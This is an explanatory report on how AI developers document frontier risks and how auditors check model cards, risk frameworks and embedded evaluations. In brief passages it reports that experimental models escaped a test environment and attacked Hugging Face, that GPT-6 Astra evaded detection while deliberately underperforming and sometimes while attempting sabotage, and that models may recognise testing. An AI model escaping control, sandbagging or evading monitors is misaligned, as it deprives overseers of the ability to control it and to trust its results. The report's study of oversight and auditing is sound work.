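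6. *Residual risk.* Someone with authority judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose the developer decides that a score below 40% on the laboratory problems would rule out serious help to a novice. The model scores 35%, but after engineers improve the instructions and let it search scientific papers, it scores 48%. The first score was only a lower bound on what the model could do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound.

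The 48% does not prove that the model could help a novice make a weapon either, because the test uses written answers as a proxy for laboratory work. OpenAI accepts that such tests can help rule out a level but can't establish that a model has reached it, so it also consults experts and may commission more expensive outside tests. In some cases where it couldn't rule out a level, it treated the model as having reached it.

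GPT-6 Astra went through a similar sequence for cybersecurity. OpenAI first judged that the model might reach "Critical", its highest level, so it strengthened the safeguards and then ran more tests. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, it could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the individual steps. The safeguards include new monitoring, which adds about 20% in computing overhead according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

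Scoring by likelihood and severity starts from a different place. For a single threat, the expected extra harm from releasing a model is roughly

number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

Suppose that 20 groups attempt a biological attack each year, that the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and that a successful attack kills 5,000 people. The expected extra harm is then 20 × 0.004 × 5,000 = 400 deaths a year. With two attempts a year instead of 20, the expected extra harm is 40 deaths a year.

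A dangerous-capability test provides evidence about the difference in success rates but not about the number of attempts, and past incidents are too few to estimate that number well. Assessors who start from capability can decide without guessing it, which is sensible for events that have rarely or never happened.

The drawback is that a model receives the same level whether the developer offers it to 50 vetted laboratories or to hundreds of millions of people. The developer considers this exposure only at the final step, when deciding whether to release the model. If safeguards stopped the model from helping in 95% of the attempts above, the expected extra harm would fall from 400 deaths to 20, and somebody would have to decide whether 20 was acceptable. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm at this point, but its framework sets no numerical limit. It is therefore much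 easier for an outsider to check the level against its definition than to check the release decision.

### Four current formats

OpenAI uses two frameworks at once. The older one is the Preparedness Framework, which the company substantially revised in April 2025 and was rewriting again in August 2026, according to Constantin. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development, which is why the GPT-6 Astra card covers internal use.

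The Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It covers four categories of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and defines three tiers for three of them.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps about as much as public sources, or assists with known methods of attack | Lets small organisations scale up their attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
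| CBRN | Gives minor help to experts | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself with laboratory equipment |
| Loss of control | Works below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitors can't rule out that it is evading control |
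| Harmful manipulation | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

OpenAI measures the model's help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, developers could compare each model with the one before it and find only a small increase every time. OpenAI commits only to "appropriate" safeguards, and the framework does not list them for each tier, so an auditor would have to look elsewhere for a specific requirement.

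Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a written argument. In a 2025 pilot, the company asked whether one of its models might sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave its reasons for thinking this unlikely and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, covering the company's models together instead of one launch at a time. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue certain training runs on their most advanced models. It describes a full safety case, a complete argument backed by evidence, as an aspiration.

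The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers for a Safety and Security Model Report on each model that poses "systemic" risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reads commitments 2 to 4 of the Code as covering risk assessment and commitments 5 and 6 as covering safeguards. The Model Report brings the results together. It has five main parts:

- a description of the model and its behaviour
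- the reasons for releasing it, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- a record of how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks
- reports from outside evaluators, where there are any
- material changes to the risks since the previous report.

The developer sends the report to the Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report. It need not update it if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. A serious incident can trigger an earlier update.

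| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's risk reports | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | OpenAI's models | OpenAI's models covered by the two laws | Anthropic's models together, at a given date | One model |
| Risk areas | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Include weapons and sabotage by the model | The same four as OpenAI's legal framework, and any others the developer identifies |
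| Result | High or Critical, or neither | A tier from 1 to 3, except for manipulation | An overall judgement with reasons | The developer's own tiers, or other criteria where tiers do not suit |
| Main reader | The public, through system cards | Regulators and the public | The public, with some redactions | The AI Office |

All four call for threat scenarios, test results, safeguards and a decision. Their risk levels are harder to compare, and even OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm differently. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A risk could therefore be too small for the Preparedness Framework but well within the scope of the legal framework. An Anthropic risk report has no tier to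 compare with either definition, and because it covers several models, readers may not be able to tell how much each one contributes to the risk.

### The missing tiers

The Frontier Governance Framework led to a dispute within four months. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on 14 September that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards gave a tier in any of the four categories. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the law lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

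OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It pointed to its system cards and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. The objection was awkward for OpenAI because the company had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

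OpenAI's framework is looser than Forlini's description of it as a commitment to assess every new model in four categories and assign it a tier in each. OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could not have assigned a tier in that category, and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It commits to documenting its results in a Model Report and publishing "details" in system cards or elsewhere, but does not expressly promise to publish the tiers.

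Other parts of the text support the Midas Project's position. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a residual risk. If it followed that procedure, it should have had tiers to report for at least some of the categories. OpenAI also says the Model Report is the transparency report required by SB 53, in which a developer must publicly summarise the assessments it made under its framework. A court or regulator would have to decide whether a summary can leave out the tier.

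Readers can work out some of the missing tiers. OpenAI's description of Critical cybersecurity capability closely matches Tier 3 for cyber offence, and its definitions of High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry closely match Tier 2. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the levels for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

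| Risk category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High, so probably Tier 2 | Critical, so probably Tier 3 |
| CBRN | High, so probably Tier 2 | High, so probably Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers exist | No tiers exist |
| Loss of control | Below High for self-improvement; tier unclear | High for self-improvement; tier unclear |

The complaint is therefore strongest on loss of control. AI self-improvement covers only part of that risk, so a model's self-improvement level does not determine its loss-of-control tier. The GPT-6 Astra card has plenty of relevant evidence, but it is mixed. A Tier 2 model must be able to *reliably* evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. GPT-6 Astra reliably evaded detection when it deliberately underperformed, but only sometimes when it attempted sabotage. Two careful readers could put it in different tiers,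 and OpenAI, which had the full results, was much better placed to decide.

Later cards still used the Preparedness levels. OpenAI made six changes to the GPT-6 Astra card by 29 September, none of which added a tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again has biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the headings of its preparedness assessment.

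The Midas Project had brought a similar complaint in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity without applying certain safeguards against misalignment. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents, according to Fortune. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

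In both cases the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and held most of the evidence. An auditor with only the published documents could confirm that a card gives no tier, but could not tell whether OpenAI had assigned tiers internally and left them out or had never assigned them. Never assigning them would be more serious, because OpenAI would have failed to carry out the assessment, not just to disclose the result. To find out, the auditor would need the unpublished Model Report and the advice that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave before each release.

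Documents can also be wrong about what happens inside a company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws over a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental models carried out on Hugging Face in July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If they are true, an auditor who relied on public assurances would have found nothing wrong until after the attack, although the monitoring logs might have shown the problem weeks earlier.

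### Comparing one laboratory with another

System cards are a poor guide for a buyer or regulator who wants to know which of two companies' models is safer. Campsie and colleagues found that some companies report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. Even when two cards include the same test, the companies may have used different subsets of the questions, given their models different tools, or allowed different amounts of reasoning before each answer. The leading models all score near the maximum on older tests, so small differences mean little. Harder tests can separate the models again, but they break the comparison with earlier models.

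Some new tests are also private. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics. Keeping the results private makes it less likely that the model saw the answers in training, but it also prevents competitors and auditors from running the test independently. The test is also small, so its scores are imprecise. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 results correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 45% to 83%. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and it would be unwise to use it to rank two models.

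STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, addresses part of this problem. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and began with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain:

- which threat the test is relevant to
- how they built and graded the test
- which version of the model they tested, and how they tried to bring out its full ability
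- how well the model performed, and how uncertain the result is
- how people or other baselines performed
- how the result affected their conclusion about risk.

The proposal includes a three-page template and example answers. In the laboratory example, a developer following STREAM would have to describe the search tool and improved instructions used to get the 48% score. A reader could then see why another company's model that scored 35% might not be safer. STREAM standardises the report but leaves the choice of test to the developer, so two complete reports can still contain scores that can't be compared. Running a shared test under the same settings would make the scores comparable, but it would also give developers a fixed target to train for.

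Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat want a standard layout for the whole system card. They group its contents into four categories: the system and its intended use, the model and its data, test results, and limitations and known biases. They would also give each safety flaw a permanent identifier, an "AI Safety Hazard ID", modelled on the CVE numbers that identify security flaws in ordinary software. Developers would record in the card which flaws they had fixed.

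SecureBio found weak refusals in one version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI supplied another version that passed the same test. If the flaw had an identifier, an auditor could ask any company using the model whether its version was affected. Identifiers are less suited to dangerous capabilities, such as finding unknown security vulnerabilities, because defenders want the same ability and the developer may not intend to remove it.

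## How auditors use model cards and risk assessments

A model card and a risk assessment give an auditor the developer's account of a system. The auditor has to decide which parts to check and what evidence would settle each one. A typical audit has eight steps: agree the scope, collect the documents, extract the claims, rank them by risk, choose tests, gather evidence, report the findings and follow up.

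### The 2020 framework

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for companies that audit their own AI products before launch. Nearly all of the researchers worked at Google, and five of the nine had also written the original model-card paper. Their audit has five stages:

- *Scoping.* The auditors establish what the product is for, look at similar products and write down who could be affected. They hardly touch the system itself.
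- *Mapping.* They find out who built which part and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each.
- *Artifact collection.* They work through a checklist of documents that should exist, including the model card and the datasheet.
- *Testing.* They try to make the system fail, starting with the failures they ranked as most serious.
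- *Reflection.* They compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write the report.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the stages with two invented products. One was a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. Auditors could approve it if the company retrained the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the feature. The other was a tool for screening reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The company might cancel that project. Auditing this early is an advantage because an outside auditor who arrives after launch can't prevent harm that has already happened.

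However, internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, as the researchers acknowledge. The paper is also more useful as a description of the procedure than as evidence that it works, because both products are invented.

### From scope to claims

The same steps apply to an outside audit. Suppose a retailer uses a model that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 60.

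To agree the scope, the auditor takes the model's version and purpose from the card, and the people it affects from the risk assessment. The auditor still has to find out what else is in the retailer's hiring process. For example, a filter might remove applicants who live far from the shop before the model scores anyone. The vendor didn't build the filter, so it won't be on the card, but it could affect who gets a job more than the model does. The auditor also has to check whether the retailer uses the model as the vendor intended, which requires separate tests.

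Next, the auditor asks for the card, the risk assessment, the test records behind them and any earlier audits. Raji and colleagues warn that documents are often scattered across teams or missing. An internal auditor can sometimes make the product team write a missing document, while an outsider may only be able to report that it doesn't exist. The researchers also advise against yes-or-no questions, which encourage box-ticking. "How did you decide who could be harmed?" is a better question than "Did you assess harms?"

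The auditor then divides the documents into claims that can be true or false separately. Suppose the vendor writes, "We tested version 4.2 on 20,000 applications and it works equally well for men and women." The version, the number of applications and the equal performance are separate claims, and the auditor can't test the last one until the vendor says how it measured performance. Listing a safeguard in the risk assessment also implies a claim that it exists and works.

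Here are five claims from the imaginary card:

| Claim on the card | Criterion | Evidence requested | Test | Possible findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All customers use version 4.2, the version we tested." | The tested and running versions are identical | The saved model from the test and the copy on the retailer's server | Compare the digital fingerprints of the two files | *Supported:* they match. *Contradicted:* the retailer runs version 4.3. *Untestable:* the vendor kept no copy of the tested model. |
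| "Women pass at no less than 80% of the rate for men." | A ratio of at least 0.8 | Last year's scores, with each applicant's sex as they reported it | Recalculate the ratio and its confidence interval | *Supported:* the whole interval is above 0.8. *Contradicted:* it is all below 0.8. *Untestable:* the retailer has no data on sex, or too little. |
| "An applicant's age does not affect the score." | Otherwise identical applications get the same score | Permission to submit test applications | Submit 500 pairs that differ only in graduation year | *Supported:* no consistent difference. *Contradicted:* earlier graduates score lower. *Untestable:* the vendor refuses permission. |
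| "A recruiter reviews every rejection." | A person examined each rejected application | Activity logs and interviews with recruiters | Check 300 randomly chosen rejections | *Supported:* a recruiter read all 300. *Contradicted:* the software rejected some on its own. *Untestable:* the logs don't record who opened a file. |
| "We trained the model on representative data." | None until the vendor says whom the data represents | A breakdown of the training data by job, region and group | Compare it with the retailer's applicants | *Supported:* the two are similar. *Contradicted:* nearly all the data comes from office jobs. *Untestable:* the vendor can't say whom the data represents. |

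The finding on the claim about women can depend on the number of applicants. Suppose 800 of 2,000 men (40%) and 560 of 2,000 women (28%) passed. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.76, so the data contradicts the claim. If only 100 women had applied and 28 had passed, the interval would be about 0.51 to 0.96, and the auditor could neither support nor contradict the claim.

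Auditors shouldn't count an untestable claim as a pass. They should also report why they couldn't test it, because the remedy depends on the reason. A vendor can quickly rewrite a claim that is too vague to test, but it can't recover a model it has deleted.

### Using the risk assessment to direct effort

No auditor can test every claim equally thoroughly. The ratings in the risk assessment suggest where to start, and basic statistics show how much more work a serious harm requires. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random, independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the auditor needs enough clean tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

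n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Suppose the software sometimes rejects a good applicant because it misreads the file. The vendor rates this harm as high, and the auditor wants to rule out a rate above 1%, which takes about 300 tests without a failure. For a harm rated low, such as sending the same email twice, it may be enough to rule out a rate above 10%, which takes about 30 tests without a failure.

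The vendor may have rated a harm too low, so the auditor should check the reasons for the ratings and test a few of the low-rated harms as well. In the 2020 framework, auditors revise the likelihood of each failure after testing, based on the failures they observed. They judge severity from the social impact assessment and interviews.

Harms that the developer never listed are a more serious problem. Even experts who try to be thorough leave things out, and an auditor who tests only what is on the list will miss them too. The smile detector's original card listed factors such as age, gender, skin type and lighting. When Raji and colleagues considered the same kind of detector in a photo booth, they realised that it could fail people with autism and people from cultures with different customs about smiling. Neither group was on the card, although five people worked on both papers.

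Auditors therefore need to set aside time to search for missing harms. Drafting their own list before reading the developer's helps, because new categories are hard to think of after seeing someone else's. They can then compare both lists with a published taxonomy and with records of past incidents. Raji and colleagues recommend bringing in independent experts and people from marginalised groups, whose experience may expose assumptions that the developers don't know they are making. They also suggest asking reviewers whether they might later regret their first judgement.

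Users are another good source, because they often use a product in ways its designers did not expect. At the retailer, the auditor might read applicants' complaints and find several from people who had taken time off to care for a relative. If the risk assessment has no entry for career breaks, the auditor can submit pairs of applications with and without a two-year gap. A large difference in scores would lead to two findings, one about the model and one about the assessment that missed the problem.

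Companies also present outside testing as a remedy for blind spots, as in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This works only if the outside testers can choose some of the questions, because an evaluator hired to check a fixed list of risks will probably not find others.

### Reporting and following up

For each claim, the auditor reports the criterion, the evidence and the finding. When the document is an argument, as Anthropic's risk reports are, the auditor also has to judge whether the evidence justifies the conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did this for the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The review concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which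 is different from finding that the risk was high.

METR reached a more favourable conclusion about the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, a disagreement that a single pass or fail would have hidden.

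The report should lead to a repair plan with a standard for success. Raji and colleagues point out that engineers who learn of unequal performance will want to know how small the gap must be. The auditor must also repeat tests the model has already passed, because retraining can change its behaviour in unexpected ways. For instance, retraining the hiring model to raise women's pass rate might cause it to start penalising older applicants.

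### What documents cannot replace

An auditor who has only documents can check whether they are complete and consistent, but not whether they are true. With more access, the auditor can run other tests.

| Access | What the auditor can do with the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Documents only | Look for gaps and contradictions in the vendor's account |
| Black-box | Submit applications and see the scores |
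| Output probabilities | See how close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | Examine the model's parameters and internal calculations, or train it further to see how its behaviour changes |
| Data, logs and staff | Check the training data, see what recruiters did and ask them why |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives the auditor concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box tests are easy to repeat and can be used on models with quite different designs. They also avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

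Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that seeing only a model's outputs is not enough, because the auditor has to guess which inputs might cause a failure. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for such inputs directly, or look for the reasons behind an answer. Training the model further can also reveal abilities that its refusals normally hide.

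The hiring example supports the same conclusion, for a simpler reason. Submitting test applications would settle only the claim about age. The other four claims depend on a saved file, the retailer's records, the activity logs and the training data.

Financial auditors had to learn a similar lesson. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". After a major fraud scandal and a new US anti-corruption law in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting software, and auditors had to examine the software itself.

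Outside evaluators have often tested only the final versions of the most advanced AI models, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some serious risks appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes black-box results weaker evidence of how it behaves in practice. Apollo evaluates AI models and hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the attack involved experimental models, and testing a released model would provide only weak evidence about those.

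### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside auditors have usually been independent but without much access, while internal auditors have had access without much independence. In late 2026, two AI companies began placing outside evaluators in their offices to try to combine independence with access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like" access. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests can go wrong and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms and notes that Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

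OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. The published terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks, from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and some of the researchers |
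| What the company can remove | Information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Confidential information, on request, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | No results about internal-only models | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
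| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected the conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and that committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because an important reason to embed evaluators is to examine models before release.

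Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept a promise of employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities, though only within one large training run that OpenAI agreed to open to it.

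Apollo Research considered the right to explain the limits of its work essential, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users.

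METR's assessment at Anthropic shows that redactions can limit the evidence in a public report even when evaluators have deep access. The evaluators spent over eleven weeks there between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions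 about risk, and it published a list of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. She justified them by saying the information could help other developers move faster, and declined to give the committee the full report. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is reasonable because Anthropic could let a few people check the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

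### Audit cards

Readers can weigh an evaluation properly only if they know about conditions like these. Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card as a standard way to report them, either as a separate document or as part of a model or system card. They based the design on 25 earlier papers and refined it after interviewing 10 experts. An audit card covers six features:

- *Auditor identity:* the auditors' expertise and background.
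- *Evaluation scope:* what they tested, for what purpose, and what changes would make the result out of date.
- *Methodology:* how they ran the tests and interpreted the scores.
- *Resource access:* how much access, time, money and computing power they had.
- *Process integrity:* who chose the auditors, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had.
- *Review mechanisms:* who checked the work, and how readers can report errors.

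Throughout their work, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. For example, an auditor who uses written answers as a proxy for laboratory work should explain why the proxy is a good one and what it leaves out.

The researchers used these features and principles to score their 20 evaluation reports, giving 1 point for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

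| Principle or feature | Average score, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Evaluation scope | 1.25 |
| Methodology | 1.15 |
| Justification | 1.10 |
| Review mechanisms | 1.10 |
| Auditor identity | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Resource access | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | 0.15 |
| Overall | 0.86 |

Access and integrity had the lowest average scores because very few reports discussed them. Only seven reports mentioned access and three mentioned integrity, and none earned more than one point for either. The three that mentioned integrity mostly described contracts with the people who took the tests as a human comparison for the model, rather than contracts with the auditors. No report explained what would make its results out of date.

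Outside evaluators did little better than developers. The seven reports by Apollo, METR and government AI safety institutes averaged 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the 13 developer reports, but all seven scored zero for integrity. None of them documented the evaluator's independence, which is odd because independence is the main advantage an outsider offers. The terms that Transluce published in 2026 on payment, staff selection and access are a clear improvement.

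The scores use a coarse three-point scale and cover a small sample of 20 reports. The study also found little official pressure to disclose these facts. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only eight called for reporting on integrity and two for reporting on access.

The interviews suggest that reports omit so much partly because some evaluators lacked time or thought that technical details were enough to show the quality of their work. Readers mostly judged evaluators by reputation. This may work in a small field where people know each other, but it will become less reliable as the field grows.

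### Do standard documents save time?

The evidence that standard formats save auditors time is mostly indirect. Participants in the study by Bogucka and colleagues finished 17% to 25% sooner with a one-page card than with a long report, but their task was to write a short email. METR's assessment at Anthropic, by contrast, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If an auditor spends a fifth of such a project finding and reading documents, and a standard format cuts that time by 25%, the whole audit becomes only 5% shorter.

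Standardising audit methods could save more work than standardising documents. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, Eticas reuses its audit process, grading rules and report format for every client, and its tests and severity thresholds for every system of the same type. But for each new audit it has to set the scope, run the tests and write the findings. Standardisation therefore saves a lot of design work, but auditors still have to do much of the investigation each time.

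Documentation also takes time to write. Staufer and colleagues warn that audit cards would add to the work of auditors who are already short of time and money, especially in small organisations. If a model card and risk assessment take 60 hours to prepare and save each auditor 15 hours, it takes four audits to recover the preparation time. A hiring model sold to many retailers might easily be audited that often, but a model that one hospital built for itself might not.

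A randomised trial could measure the time saved directly. Researchers would give experienced auditors small systems that take about a day to audit. Half would receive a standard card and risk assessment, and the other half would receive the same information as ordinary project files. If an audit takes eight hours on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 hours, the researchers would need about 63 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% saving at the 5% significance level. The audits would take about 1,000 hours in total.

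They should also plant faults in the systems, as Bhat and colleagues did in their trial of DocML, and count how many each group finds. Some faults should contradict a statement in the documents, and others should be unmentioned. If the auditors with standard documents finish sooner but miss more of the unmentioned faults, the documents are saving time by narrowing the search.

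## Checking a system against its stated intended use

An auditor can confirm every figure on a model card and still miss the main problem if the customer is using the model on people, or for decisions, that the developer's tests didn't cover. To check for this, the auditor needs a statement of intended use specific enough to compare with actual use.

### Making the statement testable

Suppose the vendor of the sepsis model writes in the card's intended-use field, "This model helps hospitals identify patients at risk of sepsis." Almost any use in a hospital would fit that description. The auditor can ask the vendor to replace the sentence with seven conditions.

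| Condition | Rewritten statement | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Warn of sepsis likely to begin within 12 hours, by raising an alert when the score reaches 0.5 | Software settings with a different threshold |
| User | Emergency nurses who have completed the vendor's training | Alerts sent to staff with no training record |
| Affected population | Patients aged 18 or over who have not yet had sepsis during this stay | Alerts for children, or for patients already under treatment for sepsis |
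| Input | Vital signs from the past hour and a blood count from the past 12 hours | Scores calculated from older or missing results |
| Setting | Emergency departments of general hospitals | Alerts for beds in other departments |
| Human review | A nurse examines the patient within 15 minutes, and nobody starts treatment on the alert alone | Antibiotic orders that come before any record of an examination |
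| Exclusions | Not for intensive care, and not for deciding who can go home | Discharge rules that mention the score |

The vendor has to supply these answers, since an auditor who invented them would be testing the system against a guess. If the vendor refuses, the auditor can use the test data instead. A vendor that tested the model only on adults in emergency departments has evidence only for that use, however broadly it words the model card.

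The vendor's other documents also help establish the intended use. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including its specific context and conditions. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The definition covers what the provider states in its instructions, technical documentation, and sales and promotional material. If the vendor limits the model to emergency departments in the card but promises "protection on every ward" in a brochure, the auditor should report the conflict and test both claims.

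The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a hospital might leave the alerts on after moving a patient from the emergency department to intensive care. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an accuracy figure for some other use would not count as performance in this sense.

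*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2023) proposed a separate document for this information. A use case card has a template and a diagram, both based on the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for drawing software designs. The diagram shows who interacts with the system and how. A precursor, *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022), needed to make few changes to the standard software template. It renamed four of the template's fields so that they cover what the system is for, who uses it, whom it affects and how people might misuse it, and added only a field for application areas.

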